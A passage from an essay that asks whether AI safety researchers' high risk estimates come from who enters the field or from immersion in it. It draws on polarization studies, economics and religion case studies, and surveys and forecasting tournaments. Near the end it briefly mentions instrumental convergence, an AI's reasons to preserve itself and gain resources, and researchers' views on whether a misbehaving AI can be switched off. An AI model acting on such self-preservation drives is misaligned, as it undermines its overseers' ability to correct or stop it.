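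The evidence that thinking about a topic makes people's views more extreme is weaker than the evidence for the effect of repetition. Shelly Chaiken and Suzanne Yates found in 1985 that thinking had this effect only on people whose beliefs and feelings about the topic already agreed. In 2011 Joshua Clarkson, Zakary Tormala and Christopher Leone reported that the effect weakened when people had several minutes to think, apparently because they ran out of good thoughts and became less sure of the ones they had. Since the effect can weaken within five minutes, it would be rash to assume that it keeps growing for ten years.

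### Company and effort

People who discuss a subject with others who lean the same way tend to lean further that way afterwards, which psychologists call group polarization. In a 1969 study by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who liked Charles de Gaulle liked him more after a group discussion, and students who disliked Americans disliked them more. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty Colorado residents discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. After short discussions, the Boulder groups had become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the answers people gave privately.

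Part of this is learning. If four people each know a different argument for the same conclusion, each can learn three more from the others. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and found that such exchanges had a larger effect (an average correlation of 0.75) than the wish to compare well with the group (0.44). But the arguments in such a group are a lopsided sample of those that exist. When organisers supply balanced material and mix people of different views, those views can converge instead. James Fishkin and colleagues gathered 523 American voters for a weekend in 2019, and on the most divisive proposals Republicans and Democrats mostly moved towards each other.

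A research field resembles the Boulder groups more than Fishkin's weekend. But polarization that comes from exchanging arguments should slow as people run out of arguments their colleagues haven't heard. A newcomer's views might therefore shift a lot in her first year and very little in her tenth.

The last route is effort justification, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. For a 1959 study, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited women to join a discussion group on sex. Some first had to read obscene words aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words and some did neither. All then heard a deliberately dull recording of the group discussing animal behaviour. Women gave the discussion an average score of 97.6 after the embarrassing initiation, compared with 81.8 after the mild one and 80.2 after none.

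Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson reproduced the result in 1966 with electric shocks, but a more recent study has weakened support for the theory behind it. Aronson and Mills relied on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people change their attitudes to get rid of an uncomfortable conflict with their behaviour. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported repeating another classic dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. Contrary to the theory's prediction, students who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own opinion didn't change that opinion more than students who had no choice. The study didn't test effort justification itself, which still rests mostly on small, old studies. If effort justification is real, a researcher who gave up a good salary to work on AI risk might overrate her field's value, but she would have less need to overrate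 the danger.

These experiments are a poor guide to how a career affects beliefs. Apart from the repetition studies, which ran for weeks, most lasted less than an hour. The participants were usually students with no stake in the subject, and the experimenters often measured liking or truth ratings rather than probabilities. Small shifts could add up over a career, but people also have time to forget, meet critics and see predictions fail.

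The invented population used earlier to illustrate selection allows a crude comparison with immersion. Beliefs in that population had a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural log-odds, so a shift of half a standard deviation, about the size of the repetition effect, would multiply a person's odds by 2.1. The entry rule in that example produced a 17-fold difference in odds between specialists and everyone else, and the actual gap between safety researchers and superforecasters was a factor of about 110. Immersion would need to produce several such shifts, all permanent and in the same direction, to have as large an effect as selection can.

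### Telling immersion from learning

Learning also changes beliefs over time, and to the person whose beliefs are changing, it can feel the same as the effect of immersion. One test is whether the change follows from arguments that can be stated and checked. Suppose a researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% when she joined the field and puts it at 40% five years later. Her odds have risen sixfold, from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9. She explains the change by citing two experimental results, each of which she says was twice as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the results are independent, together they justify multiplying her odds by four, so they explain only part of the change.

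That ratio of two is the likelihood ratio. If the results are independent, together they justify multiplying her odds by four. The remaining factor of 1.5 is unexplained. It may come from other things she learned but forgot to mention, or from her colleagues' influence. Critics can also dispute her ratio of two, which usefully shifts the argument from her motives to the experiments.

*Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) describes examples from philosophers of religion. One lost his faith in his second year of university while reading David Hume's *Dialogues*, which he thought had undermined every rational reason he had for believing in God. Anyone can read the same book and judge whether he was right to change his mind. Another went from atheism to belief after studying many arguments, and said he kept rechecking them because he knew people's views can polarise. By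 contrast, a professor at a Christian college said he would redo his reasoning if philosophy led him to a conclusion contrary to scripture, so his beliefs could become more sophisticated without being open to correction.

The test can be wrong in two ways. Experienced people know things they can't put into words, so an engineer's unease about a bridge may be well founded even if she can't yet say what is wrong with it. Clever people can also produce arguments for a belief they hold for other reasons. It therefore helps to check whether the person's belief has both strengthened and weakened with the evidence, and whether the same arguments also change outsiders' beliefs.

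### Do economics students become selfish?

Many economic models assume that people pursue their own interests, and critics have long suspected that students who spend years with these models start to behave that way. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru et al., 2019) lists some possible mechanisms. Students might come to believe that people are as selfish as the models assume. They might also use the theory to excuse selfish acts, or adopt selfish values to reconcile their beliefs with what they study.

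Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan made the best-known case for a training effect in 1993. They had Cornell students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Economics majors betrayed 60% of the time and other students 39%. Selection could explain that gap, but betrayal became rarer towards graduation among the other students and hardly changed among the economics majors.

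Frank and his colleagues also questioned students in two microeconomics classes and an astronomy class at the beginning and end of a term. They asked, for example, whether the students would return a lost envelope containing $100. The answers became more cynical in the class whose teacher emphasized the obstacles to cooperation than in the other two. This comes closer to showing a training effect, but the students had chosen their classes and were answering hypothetical questions.

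Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) argues that it is preferable to measure selfishness by what people do. In 1996, Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left stamped, addressed envelopes, each containing $10, in classrooms at George Washington University. People returned 56% of the envelopes left in economics classrooms and 31% of those left in other classrooms. This suggests that cynical answers to a questionnaire may not carry over into behaviour, though 64 envelopes are too few to prove that economists are unusually honest.

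*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) examines donations by students at the University of Zurich. Every term the university asks its students whether they want to give a small sum to two social funds, so its records show what the same people did before and during their studies. The psychologist Adam Grant gives figures for a Swiss study of more than 28,000 students that appears to be this one. In that study, the share of students who ever donated to needy classmates was 62% in economics and 69% in other subjects. Among new students who had not yet attended a lecture, 71% of those starting economics gave, compared with 75% of the rest.

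The gap in giving was four percentage points before these students had studied any economics, and seven points overall. Selection can't simply be credited with four points and training with three, because the two gaps come from different sets of students. The larger one covers students at every stage, including some who started in earlier years and excluding those who had dropped out. Frey and Meier concluded that economics education did not make students give less and that selection explained the difference. Grant is more cautious and thinks training could still push people further in the direction they already lean.

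Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) report the most direct recent test in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*. They used experiments to measure the social preferences of students on four intermediate microeconomics courses, and also measured the students' political opinions and beliefs about other people. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group being studied over the same period. This removes any difference in selfishness that existed between the groups at the start, and any change common to both, such as everyone becoming more selfish before exams.

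In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi and his colleagues found that taking an intermediate economics course had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they expected others to be, whatever the content of the course. Students' policy views didn't seem to change much either. The sample came from one American university, and each course lasted one semester. Students on an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one already, so any effect of first exposure to economics would have come before the measurements began.

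Some comparisons of first-term and final-term students suggest that both selection and training affect beliefs, but attrition could produce the same pattern. Studies that follow the same students over time provide little evidence of a large training effect.

### Why are so many philosophers of religion religious?

In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers, 47 of whom specialised in the philosophy of religion. Of those specialists, 72.3% accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with just under 12% of the other philosophers. They repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider population, and the figures were 78% and 17%, excluding people who took neither side. On a related question, 74% of the specialists and 13% of the others thought that a designer explains why the laws of physics allow life.

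Among philosophers of all specialties who answered both surveys, the share of theists rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, so eleven more years in philosophy had almost no net effect on belief in God. Conversions in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and most of these philosophers were well past the age when students lose or find a faith.

De Cruz put open questions to philosophers of religion, from graduate students to emeritus professors, to learn how they had come to their views, and analysed 139 replies. Religious identity or experience was the most common reason for choosing the field, and 43.9% mentioned either that or their upbringing. Only ten, all Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their views. She also asked respondents how their religious beliefs had changed over time, especially since they became philosophers, and two coders sorted the answers.

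| Change in religious belief | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Little or none | 25 |
| Better grounded or more sophisticated | 23 |
| Less extreme or dogmatic | 22 |
| From belief to atheism or agnosticism | 17 |
| From atheism or agnosticism to belief | 13 |
| From one religious view to another | 5 |
| Other, including complicated histories | 33 |

More people had lost religious belief than had gained it, the opposite of what one would expect if the field turned people into theists. De Cruz also noted that 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics were former believers, whereas only 11 of the 85 current theists were former atheists or agnostics. She put this down to selection, since people who have never been religious are less likely to find the subject interesting.

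Grouping the same counts by people's original views shows that atheists and agnostics were more than twice as likely as believers to switch sides. Excluding the 21 respondents with other views or no stated view, 11 of the 32 people who began as atheists or agnostics (34%) had become theists, while 12 of the 86 who began as believers (14%) had stopped believing. This may mean that the field pulls people towards the majority view, or that people who have recently become religious are drawn to the philosophy of religion. But the number of believers only fell from 86 to 85, so conversion can't explain why so many people in this sample believe in God.

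The sample is weak for this purpose. De Cruz recruited volunteers through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and relied on what they remembered and were willing to say. Many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they had specialised in anything. The survey also misses people who left the field, including any who stopped believing first. De Cruz expected respondents to understate irrelevant influences, meaning causes of a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true.

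Even if the number of believers stays steady, immersion could be keeping people from changing their minds. Many philosophers in other fields probably grew up religious and later lost their faith. If philosophers of religion kept theirs because their colleagues and friends shared it, immersion would have contributed to the gap although hardly anyone converted. Frank and his colleagues may have seen something similar at Cornell, where economics students didn't become more cooperative as they got older but other students did. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare specialists with people who started with the same beliefs but went into another field.

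### The dispute over group bias

In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* (2013), Draper and Nichols, who are philosophers of religion themselves, think their field has a serious problem with bias. They describe it as too partisan, too polemical, too narrow and too ready to judge arguments by religious standards. For example, a theist could consistently admit that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God and hold that other evidence outweighs it, but theists in the field almost never do. Draper and Nichols blame unconscious bias and loyalty to religious groups, not dishonesty.

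The case that experts judge evidence in a biased way rests largely on experiments with other people. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research supporting each side. Both groups criticised the research they disliked and said afterwards that they were more convinced of their original view. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found a similar pattern in 2006 with gun control and affirmative action, and it was strongest among the participants who knew most about politics. When these participants could choose what to read, 70–75% of the arguments they picked supported their own side. If knowledge makes people better at arguing against unwelcome evidence, experts may be especially prone to this bias.

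Draper and Nichols also cite Geoffrey Cohen's experiments on welfare policy. Liberals normally preferred a generous policy and conservatives a strict one, but when Cohen told them their own party backed the opposite policy, they followed the party while believing they had judged the policy on its content. Draper and Nichols argue that religion binds people more tightly than a party does. A philosopher who gives up Christianity may lose a post at a religious college and put a religious marriage at risk, whereas giving up a theory about the nature of time threatens neither her job nor her marriage.

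Draper and Nichols's point about jobs and marriages is their most persuasive, because it identifies a risk that most other philosophers don't face. The psychological evidence is less secure. In three large survey experiments published in 2020, one of them on the death penalty, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found that people who read evidence against their view generally moved a little towards the evidence. People do criticise unwelcome evidence more harshly, but the claim that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart has not held up well. These experiments didn't test philosophers of religion, though, and Draper and Nichols admit that they lack the data to say whether the field's atheists are any less biased.

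De Cruz replies that bias among philosophers of religion is probably a smaller problem than critics suggest. If these philosophers were merely defending what they already believed, their views should hardly change, yet only 18% reported little or no change. Most said their beliefs had become more moderate, become better grounded or changed in a more complicated way.

This reply is only partly convincing. De Cruz's coding counts a believer who finds better arguments for his existing belief as having changed, but a biased search for arguments would produce the same result. The 23 people in that category and the 25 who reported little or no change add up to 48, about a third of the sample, whose conclusions seem to have stayed the same. But 35 people, a quarter of the sample, had moved between belief and unbelief or from one religious view to another, which is hard to reconcile with a field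 in which nobody can hear an opposing argument. The views of 22 people had become less extreme, which also counts against the idea that a like-minded field must radicalise its members.

De Cruz is more worried by what philosophers of religion never consider. Most of them treat Christianity, a general belief in one God and scientific naturalism as the serious options, and ignore polytheism, Taoism and many others. She compares them to someone who picks the best of three answers to a puzzle, then discovers that the book is missing pages and there were thirty answers. That person should become less confident even if she judged the three fairly. Colleagues can narrow the range of views people consider without pushing anyone towards a particular one, so a study that only counts conversions would miss this effect.

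### How the two effects compare

In both fields, most of the measured difference seems to come from who enters them. More than half of the gap in giving at Zurich existed before the first lecture, and the semester-long courses that Girardi and his colleagues studied had no detectable effect. Among De Cruz's philosophers, conversions barely changed the number of believers. Immersion may have kept some people from changing their minds, but there is little sign that it led many to adopt a new view.

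Neither field closely resembles the study of a new danger. Most people have formed habits of generosity and views about God by the time they reach university, and their families and friends help maintain them. A newcomer's estimate of the probability of an unfamiliar catastrophe has far less support from habit or from other people, so immersion may change it more.

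## Who works on AI risk, and how do their estimates compare with other people's?

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, and many of them entered the field through communities that already took the danger seriously. Their estimates of AI risk are among the highest that surveys have found. But the gap between their estimates and other people's is much smaller when everyone answers the same question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the odds of human extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did, whereas the two medians quoted at the start differ by a factor of 110.

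### How people enter the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people did technical safety research and about 500 did other safety work, such as policy. His estimate for 2022 was about 400 in total. These counts depend on what qualifies as safety work. An academic who makes image classifiers more reliable may do much the same work as a safety researcher without thinking of it as protection against catastrophe. People who do think of it that way are more likely to be listed as AI safety staff, so the count itself is skewed toward people who worry about AI risk.

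Many newcomers to AI risk work arrive through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their time and money, or the rationalist community around LessWrong. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, has long listed AI risk among the world's most pressing problems, and announced in 2025 that it would focus on advanced AI. According to *EA Survey 2022*, which polled people in the movement, recent recruits were more likely than earlier ones to have discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours or podcasts, and less likely to have discovered it through LessWrong. Among those who came through 80,000 Hours, the largest group had found the charity through their own searches, for terms such as "ethical careers".

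LessWrong and searches for ethical careers select for different people. A long-time LessWrong reader has probably met the case for AI catastrophe many times before she considers a job in AI safety. Someone who searches for "ethical careers" wants to be useful and may have no opinion about AI. If she ends up in AI safety, the field has selected her for finding the argument convincing, not for already being afraid. Most effective altruists don't work on AI, though, so the survey covers a group the field recruits from rather than the field itself.

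Training programmes often come next. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and MATS, which began in late 2021, places aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, more than three quarters of those who replied were doing alignment work, meaning research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This suggests few people quit soon after training, although alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply.

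Much of the money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. Called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, it distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff mostly fund people who want to reduce the risk, so a researcher who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to apply. But in 2023 they also offered prizes for essays that might change their views on AI, and several of the winners argued for less alarm.

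Alignment researchers are not especially hopeful about their field. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than a hundred of them for a 2024 report, and few thought that current research was on track to solve alignment before AI reaches human level. This is compatible with Van den Steen's model, in which people overrate their own projects, because a researcher can easily think that the field is failing and that her own approach is the exception.

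### Two surveys of people in the field

The best-known figure for the field is the 30% median from the 44 people who answered the 2021 survey, and it depends heavily on who replied. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their median was 70%. The median among OpenAI respondents was 26%. The median is also 26% without the institute's staff and everyone who named no employer, so the institute's pessimism alone doesn't explain why the overall figure was so high.

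Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed an overlapping group in 2020, and the median of the 75 replies was only 10%. Their question should have drawn higher answers than the 2021 one, because it also counted catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The answer format may account for more. Respondents in 2020 picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer look normal, while those in 2021 typed in their own number.

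A probability of 30% means odds nearly four times as high as a probability of 10%. Two surveys of the same small field, run within about a year of each other, therefore differed by more than a quarter of the log-odds gap between safety researchers and superforecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they read each other's reasons, argued and revised their forecasts.

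Nobody could collect a prize in 2100 for correctly forecasting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will answer. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the medians below. Catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 are left.

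| By the year | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The 3% comes from the 29 AI experts among the 80 experts. In base-ten log-odds, the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and this 3% is 0.91, less than half the 2.05 between the superforecasters and the safety researchers of 2021. The gap is smaller partly because both groups answered the same question, and probably also because the AI experts were a more mixed group than the 44 safety researchers.

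Some of the experts in the tournament may not have known much about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His impression is based on only a few teams, a small fraction of the participants.

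The experts were also more likely to belong to the communities from which the field draws its members. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An extreme hypothetical case illustrates how much this could matter. If the AI experts' answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 100%, their median would be about 3%. If 42% of these experts had attended a meetup and gave all the highest answers, the median of the rest would be about 0.7%, roughly twice the superforecasters' figure instead of eight times.

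The real effect must be smaller than that, since some people who went to meetups surely gave low answers. The 42% also covers experts on every subject, and attendees may have learned something at the meetups. Still, recruitment could explain a good part of the gap.

Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Spending months on strange questions on top of a day job is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but an odd thing for an expert to agree to. The reader suspected that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. This is plausible but untested, and the reader suggested giving the participants personality questionnaires to check.

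The results also suggest that the experts differed from the superforecasters in something more general than their views on AI. Participants who gave high estimates for risks from AI tended to give high estimates for risks from nuclear weapons and biology as well. Knowledge of machine learning wouldn't make anyone more afraid of nuclear war, but a general sense that the world is fragile would. People with that sense are probably more likely to take up work on catastrophic risk.

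### Why so few people changed their minds

Hardly any superforecasters moved towards the experts' higher estimates after months of reading their arguments, and the experts didn't move towards the superforecasters either, although both could earn money by persuading the other side. This counts only somewhat against the idea that the experts gave higher numbers simply because they knew more, since the conditions for learning were poor. The tournament had 59 questions, which McCluskey thought spread the discussion too thinly. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. In a later adversarial collaboration, people had far more time for AI alone, but the two sides still barely converged.

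Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that such stubbornness would be puzzling in people who weigh evidence methodically. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. They also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, as one would expect of people who spend their days among worried colleagues.

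Five people made up the top fifth of AI experts in reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. Superforecasters did better than experts at these predictions, but only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so immersion may partly explain their agreement too.

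Superforecasters were also selected, in their case for accuracy on short-range questions. Dramatic events rarely happen within a year or two, so this selection may favour people who are slow to believe in them. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though he admitted that he had few cases to go on and that he shared the group's concern.

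Expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to about six, so most of the gap remained.

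More recent data fit this. In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters. In the first results, from November 2025, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions about AI progress. Where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress. The four groups of experts didn't differ systematically from each other. The questions were mostly about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, so agreement on them doesn't settle how dangerous it will be. But it does suggest that the tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed less about the technology than about its consequences.

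Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed about priorities, despite disagreeing about probabilities. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when allocating $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament.

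All these estimates are unreliable. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very improbable events. The organisers also surveyed the public, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, close to the experts' 3%. But when they showed people examples of rare events and asked for the chance of human extinction from all causes as "1 in X", the answers were nearly a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by how a question is asked, but the organisers did not run the same test on them. On 38 questions about nearer events, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term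 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Do nuclear and biological experts fear their own subjects more?

The tournament also offers a rough test of whether specialists in general rate their own danger higher than other experts do. For nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the period up to 2100:

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear extinction |
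|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts on other subjects | 8% | 0.19% |
| General existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| General public | 10% | 2% |

Nuclear experts' estimate of the probability of nuclear extinction was about three times as high as that of experts on other subjects, but the two groups gave the same estimate for nuclear catastrophe. With only 13 nuclear experts, even the threefold difference could easily be chance. Experts on existential risk in general gave a slightly higher extinction estimate than the nuclear experts, and the public was the most pessimistic group. So the nuclear results show, at most, a weak tendency for specialists to fear their own subject more than other experts do.

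The forecasters' dispute about nuclear winter closely resembles the one about AI safety researchers. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. One team noted that most research on it seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, and found it hard to tell whether the frightening models had led to the campaigning or the reverse.

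Williams reports that biorisk experts gave a median of 1.01% for extinction from a natural or engineered pathogen by 2100, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. This result is weaker than it first seems because it comes from only seven experts, down from 14 in the survey before the tournament. The organisers had found some of their experts through a post on an effective altruism forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. When a reader asked about selection, they replied that their biorisk experts were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health-security conference would be.

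The biorisk experts and the superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons, even though their overall estimates differed. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate to their estimates for each route. The experts may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose.

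### Machine-learning researchers who don't reply

Since the tournament's experts were volunteers, writing to everyone in a profession would give a fairer sample. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, tried this with machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, offered them $50, and received 2,778 replies. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5%. The median was 10% for a version of the question about humans causing this outcome by failing to control advanced AI.

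These figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's 3%, because disempowerment covers more than extinction. They do show that concern extends well beyond AI safety researchers. However, 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to didn't take part, and if their views differ from those of the people who replied, the survey has non-response bias.

Suppose 182 of 1,000 researchers are "worried", meaning they put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, and that they are three times as likely to reply to a survey as the other 818. If 33% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others reply, the survey receives 60 replies from the worried and 90 from the rest. The response rate is then 15%, as it was in 2023. Worried researchers make up 40% of respondents, which is close to what AI Impacts found, but only 18% of the 1,000 researchers.

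Odds give the same answer more quickly. A share of 40% corresponds to odds of 2 to 3, and dividing by three gives 2 to 9, or 18%. If worried people were only 1.5 times as likely to reply, the true share would be 31%. The median is less sensitive to this bias. With the threefold bias, the true median would be the answer now at about the 37th percentile of the replies, so it would be no higher than 5%, and it would be near zero only if the lower answers were tiny.

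AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods gives several reasons to doubt that a threefold bias is realistic. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks, so most people had little idea that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who left early and the 5% who skipped a later extinction question were all the least worried people, the median would still be 5%. In 2022 Grace varied the names and logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She saw no consistent effect on who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

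Critics have pointed to the 15% response rate, which is low compared with the 60% or more that some medical journals want before they will publish a survey. AI Impacts answers that 15% is normal for a mailing to so many busy specialists, and that a similar survey of AI researchers by other people got 4%. This is a fair defence of its effort, but a normal response rate can still leave plenty of room for bias.

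The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected more to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read them and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or more eager to be heard.

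Dietterich's refusal is the kind of non-response that would bias the survey's result, because he declined for a reason tied to his opinion. Mitchell's reason was unrelated to opinion, but that refusal could still bias the result if senior researchers hold different views. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist funders. Grace replied that she had written one of the best summaries of the arguments against AI extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed.

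AI Impacts' best evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure comes from respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to fill in a long survey out of concern about it. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many AI safety researchers could have taken part.

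This check works less well in the other direction. Researchers who consider the whole subject silly may have given it little thought and also ignored the invitation, so they would be missing from the low-thought group too. AI Impacts let people who declined its 2024 survey say why. Only twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Grace guesses from this that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't reply because of their opinions, and thinks even that is too high. If 10% did stay out for that reason and none of them was worried, while opinions had no effect on whether everyone else replied, the 40% would fall only to about 37%.

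AI Impacts has also measured some biases directly. In 2023, women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have reduced the reported risk. None of these differences in response rate is close to a factor of three. Opinions about AI could affect replies more than sex or place of study does, but an effect that large seems unlikely because the invitation never mentioned danger.

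## Does studying AI risk make people more worried?

Hearing the arguments about AI risk seems to make some newcomers more worried, at least for a while. People with settled views hardly change them, even after weeks of paid study. Nobody knows what effect years of study have, because no published research seems to have tracked people for that long.

The ideal test would randomly assign half of a large group to study AI risk and then compare the two halves, which would rule out selection. The next best test would recruit people without regard to their opinions and record their estimates of the risk before and after they study it. Before-and-after estimates from volunteers are weaker evidence, since people who volunteer may be unusually open to persuasion. The weakest evidence is a single survey that compares people who know a lot about the subject with people who know little.

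In practice, there is a trade-off between random assignment and length of exposure. The study that randomly assigned people gave them less than five minutes of reading, and the study that kept people working longest chose them for their opinions.

### Do worried experts know more about AI risk?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed replied, and most of those emailed had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Respondents rated how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give an AI system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name.

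The better people knew the term, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways for humans to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

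Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. That would produce these results, but so would selection. People who find the danger frightening have a reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary, while those who find it silly will probably stop reading early. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but few would take that as evidence that atheists disbelieve because they don't know what it means.

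Much of the correlation may also come from a handful of people. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so there seem to have been only seven of them, and most came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If all seven knew "instrumental convergence" well, and familiarity were unrelated to worry among everyone else, the correlation across the whole sample would still be around −0.2, by a rough calculation.

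The safety researchers in the survey were somewhat less familiar than the others with difficult machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields, so a sceptic could instead argue that people worry because they don't know enough about how AI works. Neither argument works unless we know what these people believed before they learned what they know.

### A short reading, an interview and a public talk

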